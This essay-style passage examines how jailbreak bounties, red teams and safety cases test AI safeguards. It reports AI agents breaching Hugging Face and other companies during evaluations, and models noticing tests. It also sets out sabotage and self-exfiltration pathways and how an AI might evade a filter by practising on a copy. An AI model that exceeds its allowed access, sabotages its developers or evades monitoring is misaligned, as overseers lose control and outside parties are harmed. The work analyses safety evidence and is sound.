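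A failed attempt to break a safeguard is stronger or weaker evidence depending on who tried, and enough different groups have tested one safeguard to show this.

### Six trials of one safeguard

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations with a main model and cut them off if the content looks dangerous. They learn from examples that another model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

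In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who is not an expert and wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He would need detailed answers to most of his questions and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers therefore asked people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field.

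Anthropic received 800 applications for a private bounty programme and invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and so claim "over 3,000 hours". Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained answers that detailed to more than six questions.

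One report looked like a successful attack until the researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had installed the classifiers. They didn't count it, which is reasonable if the question is whether the classifiers work, but the mistake would have been just as useful to an attacker who wanted the answers.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, because he thought a partial one would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues answer that building a weapon takes many steps. In their simple model, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one, so his chance of success falls rapidly as the number of steps grows. They admit that the model treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. It also fits a complete novice best, since someone who already knew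 most of the steps might need only one of the answers that got past the defence.

The prototype in this trial refused about 44 per cent of ordinary requests, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it. The company then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and invited the public to attack a model guarded by it from 3 to 10 February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on Anthropic's website, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four $55,000 in total.

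If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it could truthfully have reported a second null result. The successes came after Anthropic offered prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, though the timing may be a coincidence. An automatic grader told participants in the public challenge whether each answer was good enough, while those in the private trial mostly got a single round of feedback and one more try. Anthropic notes that a real criminal would have no such grader. So the two trials differed in the system, the participants, the feedback and the reward, and we can't tell which mattered most.

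The results may differ partly by luck. Suppose that the two systems were equally strong and the two groups equally skilled. In the public challenge, one participant in 339 found a universal jailbreak. The chance that 183 such people would all fail is

(1 − 1/339)¹⁸³ ≈ 0.58

If we count hours instead of people, at one discovery per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is e^(−4720/3700), or about 0.28. The private bounty therefore had a search power of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 against a system as weak as the public one. By the odds formula for failed searches, someone who began at even odds that a universal jailbreak existed should still have put the chance at 22 to 37 per cent after two months of failure. One discovery is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but these figures are much less reassuring than "over 3,000 hours" suggests.

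In May 2025 Anthropic moved its bug bounty participants to a new model, Claude Opus 4, according to the company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how four further versions of the classifiers performed against paid participants, whose maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the version. In the table, a universal jailbreak is one that got the model to answer every question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, except in the public challenge, where Anthropic applied its contest rules.

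| Version | Searchers | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 invited participants | About 4,700 hours | None |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 members of the public | About 3,700 hours | One |
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | Bounty participants | 695,000 attempts | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads both together | Bounty participants | 226,000 attempts | One, after 100 hours |
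| Two-stage version | Bounty participants, and experts outside the bounty | 569,000 attempts in the bounty | None in the bounty, but the experts found some |
| Production version | Bounty participants | 198,000 attempts, about 1,700 hours | None |

The two-stage version shows most clearly how a result depends on who looks for jailbreaks. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the programme found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result alone would have made the system look much safer than it was.

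The production version has the best record, but its trial was also the smallest. Besides universal jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions. Participants found five in the two-stage version and one in the production version. If the two were equally weak, we would expect about 1.7 in a trial of 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be

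e^(−1.7) × (1 + 1.7) ≈ 0.49

So the bounty results hardly distinguish the production version from the one the experts broke. The new version may well be stronger, and it takes far less compute to run, but most of the evidence for its strength has to come from elsewhere. The researchers' automated tests on about 7,000 recorded conversations from earlier red-teaming favour some of its components, though those tests can't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

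### What red teams put in writing

A *red team* is a group assigned to test a safeguard by trying to break it. The team should report how long it worked, what access it had and how skilled its members were. For readers worried about a superintelligence, it should also report what it thinks a better attacker could do.

Sharma and colleagues do well by this standard. They give the hours with a margin of error, explain how they chose participants, and report telling participants how the system was built. They warn that their participants represent only some of the people who might attack, that new techniques will appear, and that more money might produce stronger attacks, since participants got paid as soon as an answer had half the detail. But they conclude from the trial that defending against universal jailbreaks is "tractable", and their abstract omits most of these warnings. Cunningham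 and colleagues claim "strong protection against universal jailbreaks" in their abstract and mention the experts' success against the previous version in a footnote.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested advanced AI systems since November 2023, first reports that researchers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. It then reports that an expert needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) gives the times as about ten minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one. The UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledges that every system was vulnerable but also refers to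 "huge strides".

The first half of the finding also applies to a superintelligence, which could use any jailbreak that an expert can find. The 40-fold increase is in the time people take. We can't infer from it how long a much faster or cleverer attacker would need, or whether the gap between the two models would be the same for that attacker.

Davies also compared models' general ability with their resistance to jailbreaks and found only a weak relation, with differences in ability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. If he is right, making a model more intelligent will not necessarily make it harder to jailbreak.

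*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, even for models where its tests found none. FAR.AI built a toolkit that combines known jailbreaking methods and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. An attacker using the toolkit could find one for xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the toolkit, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

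FAR.AI's wording is the most careful of the group. It writes that the result is "not a certificate of safety", that it held some attacks back, and that its figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. It also found that, for some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Red teams could do more of this by attacking the same safeguard with novices, experts and AI systems of increasing ability, then plotting how the effort needed to break it falls as the attacker improves. Even the best of these attackers would be far less capable than a superintelligence, but the curve would test the critic's expectation that safeguards get easier to circumvent as systems become more capable. To compare such curves, red teams would also have to agree on what counts as a break. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal only if it gets an answer in some detail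 to every question, while FAR.AI's definition allows failure on nearly a quarter of requests.

### Betting on the record

The critic can use this record without describing any attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences out of thirteen, and Nasr and colleagues substantially or fully broke twelve out of twelve. When the engineer proposes a new filter, the critic can say that it will probably fail because similar filters nearly always have. Her argument resembles an amateur chess player's confidence that she will lose to Stockfish, which also rests on past results.

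If those 25 defences were a random sample, we could be 95 per cent confident that at least 89 per cent of all such defences are breakable, since

0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05

The defences were not a random sample, because researchers choose what to attack and a team that fails to break a defence has less to publish. But selection explains less of this record than one might suppose. Athalye and colleagues examined every defence from one conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they didn't choose the thirteen based on whether the attacks had worked.

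Athalye and colleagues excluded two defences that came with mathematical proofs. Nasr and colleagues excluded a group of designs in which an AI agent settles its plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such an agent was certain to fail, because nothing the outsider wrote could change the plan. These designs suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. Like the isolated computer, they work by removing options from the attacker. The record is therefore strong evidence against defences that depend on a trained model to recognise an attack, but weak evidence against those that remove the attacker's options.

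"Broken" can also mean several things. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be beaten at all, and say explicitly that they did not study how hard it was. FAR.AI's prices or the institute's hours are more useful to a developer who wants to deter ordinary criminals. Raising the time an expert needs from ten minutes to seven hours will discourage many people and give the developer a chance to notice those who persist. Anthropic points out that outside the public challenge it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and fix a weakness once somebody found it.

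Those hours, like the tedious defences in software, would do much less to stop an AI working at large scale, but the AI would still have to avoid being noticed. Learning by trial and error on the real filter will leave a trail of failures, but an AI that can practise on its own copy may need only one attempt at the real one. Engineers who can't make a filter unbreakable should therefore at least keep copies of it away from the AI and check the log for failed attempts.

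The record also lets the critic make a falsifiable prediction. Anyone who concluded in 2018 that determined attackers would break the next batch of defences was right in 2020 and, after researchers had moved on to language models, right again in 2025. The critic can predict the same for the next dozen published filters, specifying a date and a budget, without knowing how anyone will break them.

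## Risk reports and safety cases from AI developers

A developer can release a filter even if a critic bets that it will fail. As long as critics have to show that a safeguard is weak, the developer may go ahead whenever they have no attack to present. In some industries, the company has to argue that its system is safe. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* reports that firms in aviation and nuclear power commonly write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

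AI developers have begun to publish risk reports and safety cases. To argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe, they have to say which catastrophes they mean, so they list threats. They then have to decide what to say about unlisted threats, which again raises the circumvention objection that a superintelligence would find a way around the safety measure that nobody had thought of.

### Six steps and four kinds of argument

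Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how a developer could write one for advanced AI. Suppose that the engineer wants to run a capable AI on his isolated computer for a year. He would go through six steps:

1. Define the whole system, including the computer, the staff and any monitoring software, and say where it will operate.
2. Replace "it won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the AI's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the server.
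3. Justify his assumptions about the setting, for instance that no outsider can steal the weights.
4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyse.
5. Identify the ways in which each part could cause one of those outcomes by itself, and argue that they are improbable enough.
6. Do the same for ways in which several parts could cause one together.

Clymer and colleagues call the outcomes in the second step threat models, although an outcome doesn't specify what the attacker knows or can do. The engineer needs attack stories only in the last two steps, after committing to a specific system, setting and period.

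He can support the last two steps with any of four kinds of argument.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What he relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody guarded it | Tests that bring out everything it can do |
| Control | It couldn't cause one with the existing safeguards in place | The same kind of tests, run against the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but won't | Good behaviour in tests that continues in use |
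| Deference | AI advisers judge it safe | Advisers at least as reliable as human experts |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this table as AI systems become more powerful. They rated sixteen example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three.

### The burden of proof

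Developers can object that nobody can rebut an undescribed attack. If the engineer has dealt with the network card, the radio waves and the gatekeeper, and the critic replies "then some other way", the engineer has nothing to answer. If that reply were enough to reject a safety case, no safety case could succeed.

The complaint would be decisive if the engineer had to prove that every possible attack fails. But he only has to show that a catastrophe is improbable enough. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent over the whole period of use as an example of a limit, and want lower limits for worse catastrophes. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities of catastrophe by each pathway on his list, and let r be the probability of catastrophe by a pathway that isn't on it. Then

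P(catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + r

Suppose that he lists eight pathways and gets each of them down to 0.01 per cent. Together they use up 0.08 of his 0.1 per cent, which leaves 0.02 per cent, or one chance in 5,000, for everything he hasn't thought of. The critic's objection is now a claim about r. She can ask why he thinks r is that small without having an attack in mind, and he can't answer by pointing to the eight pathways. A clean record wouldn't help him much either. He would need about 15,000 comparable deployments without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident, since

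(1 − 0.0002)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the critic bears the burden of proof, the engineer can leave r out of his calculation until she describes an attack. If the engineer bears it, he needs a positive reason to think r is small. Putting the burden on the engineer seems right for a system that could cause a catastrophe, but the critic still has to give reasons if she thinks r is large.

The engineer can also argue against attacks he can't describe by denying them something they all need. Suppose the weights fill 5,000 gigabytes and the computer's one cable can carry a gigabyte a day. Copying them out would take more than thirteen years, however the AI got access to the cable. This argument covers every attack that relies on the cable, including those nobody has thought of, but not attacks that use radio waves. A convincing argument that the AI doesn't want to escape would cover those too.

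In an argument from inability, a red team first identifies strategies by which the AI could cause a catastrophe. It then designs easier tasks that the AI would have to manage if it could carry out those strategies, and shows that the AI fails them even after training for them. Clymer and colleagues add that the red team must be "sufficiently competitive with users and the AI systems" at finding strategies. The developer therefore has to address the objection that the AI might think of an attack the red team did not. The red team can plausibly meet this requirement when the AI plans worse than they do, but a superintelligence would by definition be better than they are at finding strategies.

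Clymer and colleagues admit that the condition may be hard to justify even for present systems, because a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy. They also cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who found that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that the people assessing them may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave had a similar worry after analysing the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues want both, with an outside red team writing the risk case. Regulators would fund such teams so that the risk case received at least as much expert effort as the safety case. The critics would again have to come up with threats, but they would have funding and time to do it.

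Two lists written independently would also give a rough idea of how much both had missed. Suppose the developer lists eight pathways and the red team lists six, of which four are also on the developer's list. The red team has found half of the developer's pathways. If it found half of all the pathways there are, the total is

8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The two lists contain ten different pathways between them, so about two are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will usually be too low, because a pathway that one team finds hard to think of is probably hard for the other team too, and because the method can't count pathways that neither team is able to think of.

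### Anthropic's lists of pathways

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed that summer. They concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to later catastrophes was very low but not fully negligible. Misaligned actions here are those a model takes for ends its developers didn't intend. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy, and published it with a review by its own staff and another by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

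By February 2026 Anthropic was assessing a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, against eight named pathways:

1. doing safety research slightly worse than it could, across many tasks
2. sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
3. hiding flaws in code that would help future misaligned models
4. corrupting the data used to train future models
5. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
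6. running inside the company without permission for a long time
7. sabotaging research at other large AI developers
8. sabotaging decisions within major governments

The first four involve work that Anthropic might give the model, and the last two involve work for other powerful organisations. So the list seems to be based on where people use the model and what it could damage there. Each pathway specifies a goal and a place but not a method, so it is closer to a threat model than to an attack story. That is probably the right level of detail for a document like this. A reader can ask whether Anthropic has protected its training data without knowing exactly how a model would corrupt it. ARC's breaker would ask for more detail only where it affected the answer.

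Anthropic spends about ten pages on the eight named pathways, then about one on a section headed "Other pathways". That section is understandably short, since there is little to say about a threat that nobody has identified. But it has to support the estimate of r, which could easily be most of the remaining risk if the named pathways are as unlikely as Anthropic thinks.

METR read unredacted versions of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on the same model. This is a stronger check than the box players had when they showed a log to a friend, because METR could publish its criticisms. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in some places.

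METR also reviewed the part of the February report about AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic had addressed the danger of full automation, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and that this could be dangerous too. METR did not describe how a catastrophe would follow, but Anthropic could still tell from the objection what to add. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like one that Anthropic had used.

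Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic used six pathways for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the old software flaws, and added sabotage of research at other AI companies and of decisions in major governments for Claude Opus 4.8 in May. These additions closely match the last two entries on the February list, so the threats had already been identified. Anthropic may consider a pathway relevant only if the model is used where it could cause that harm, in which case the list would change with the model's customers as well as its abilities. Anyone comparing two of Anthropic's verdicts should first check whether both cover the same pathways.

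### Why arguments from inability expire

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was planning its research on safety cases, it thought that existing models lacked the abilities needed for risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that testing for those abilities was therefore enough for a safety case. This is the easiest kind of safety case to write, but it depends on models lacking those abilities, and developers are trying to make their models more capable.

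The argument can fail before the model becomes dangerous, because a model may pass one of the red team's easier tasks and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. The developer can then no longer use that task to show that the model is unable to. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for that situation, in which developers can't rule out a dangerous ability even though the model may lack it. They would have to show that their safeguards would hold or that the model wouldn't try to cause a catastrophe. The premise about the red team also becomes weaker, because a model that does better on the tasks may be better at thinking of strategies.

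A developer's safety argument can fail to cover its newest model within months. The claims about automated research in Anthropic's February report cover Opus 4.6 and less capable models. When METR published its review on 8 May, it noted that they didn't apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already built. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic claimed that the pilot report's conclusion also held for future models, but only within a specified scope. By stating such limits, a developer says in advance what would make its conclusion no longer apply, much as Popper wanted.

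When a model isn't the strongest available, its developer can argue that the risk is low by comparing it with a model already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying tendencies. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, and it covers unlisted pathways as well as the earlier assessment did. But any mistakes in that assessment carry over, because comparing the two models wouldn't reveal a pathway that Anthropic might have missed for Fable 5.

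A developer also cannot use the comparison for its most capable model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described them as two forms of the company's most capable model so far. There was no stronger model whose assessment could support the case for them, so that case had to include its own evidence.

Anthropic has also changed its verdict slightly. In May it called the risk from Opus 4.8 very low but higher than the risk from models before Mythos Preview. Small risks add up over many releases, so developers need to limit the total risk across a series of models as well as the risk from each one.

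As developers lose the ability to argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, they depend more on evidence of how it behaves. But a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere, and Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned being in a test more often than recent models had. Anthropic responded by trialling the model inside the company and testing it in environments that Anthropic believed the model couldn't tell from real use. The results looked good. Mowshowitz thought this response amounted to accepting that the ordinary tests were mostly useless.

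### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Anthropic's reports mostly assess finished models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each generation of models brings new abilities. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training.

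OpenAI organises its guidelines by safeguard, whereas Anthropic organised its reports by threat. A team has to explain how it will train the model not to misbehave, how it will contain the model if it does, and how it will detect misbehaviour. None of these safeguards depends on the model being too weak to do harm, which makes sense because the guidelines cover a process meant to make the model stronger.

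The company's approval procedure includes some of the critic's work. A colleague must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. This resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed, except that the dissenter works for the developer and may share the team's assumptions.

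OpenAI also sets out what would overturn an approval. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. An urgent alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses the run automatically. But the stated monitoring requirement is to catch *known* types of misbehaviour, so a new type might not set off an alert.

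In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz comments on the guidelines' item on "residual risk completeness" that he still worries about "the enumeration pattern". A team that works through a list may feel safer than it should, as may an engineer who patches one attack story after another. Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to and far better than current practice, but he doesn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

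OpenAI has a partial answer to the problem of testers who are less capable than the system they test. It recommends attacking the containment with versions of the model saved during the same training run, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet. This makes the red team about as capable as the model being contained. The test still relies on the models making a full effort and reporting what they find, so it gives the least assurance about a model that would keep an escape route secret for its own use.

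### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete an evaluation task. Readers can check OpenAI's earlier documents against this incident.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracked cybersecurity as an established risk but listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as research areas, because they didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. One criterion was that a risk be measurable, and an unidentified threat can't be measured. In a governance document of May 2026, OpenAI applied its risk process to models it had released, and to models in internal use only "in some cases". Its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI had therefore imagined roughly what the agents might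 do, but had paid less attention to evaluations as a place where it might happen. A list of unmonitored activities might have helped more than a more detailed attack story.

Afterwards OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let advanced models run code or use tools with internet access, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. It extended monitoring to all training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work. By November it had concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone and should train its most advanced models without live internet access. These changes would hinder many attacks besides the one that occurred.

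Anthropic's list of eight pathways to catastrophe also leaves out accidents during tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* links to a report that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. These breaches were not catastrophes, so they don't show that Anthropic was wrong to call the risk of catastrophe very low, but they are evidence that such lists miss things.

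OpenAI drew a similar lesson from other failures, which occurred during limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and concludes that developers must also watch models in use and be able to stop them. This is a reasonable way to deal with pathways nobody has listed, as long as the first failure is survivable. It offers little protection against the kind of failure Yudkowsky and Soares expect, in which the developer gets no second try.

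### Outside assessors and limits on capability

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to examine its models and safeguards, as a complement to its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but complains that they get less access than Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims:

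- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If all four claims were true, they would count against every pathway that requires a model to subvert its developers on purpose, including pathways nobody has listed. Not having seen a model attempt subversion is weak evidence unless the fourth claim is true, because attempts could otherwise have gone unnoticed. Apollo will publish its conclusions along with the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.

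Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every developer should have to prove its safeguards adequate before a model passes a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they also want limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond what people can understand. They concede a good deal to the critic by proposing to hold capability down until confidence in the safeguards has grown, rather than claiming that developers could list the threats from such a system.

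OpenAI suggests basing the limits on *perplexity* together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in their ability to get around a safeguard.
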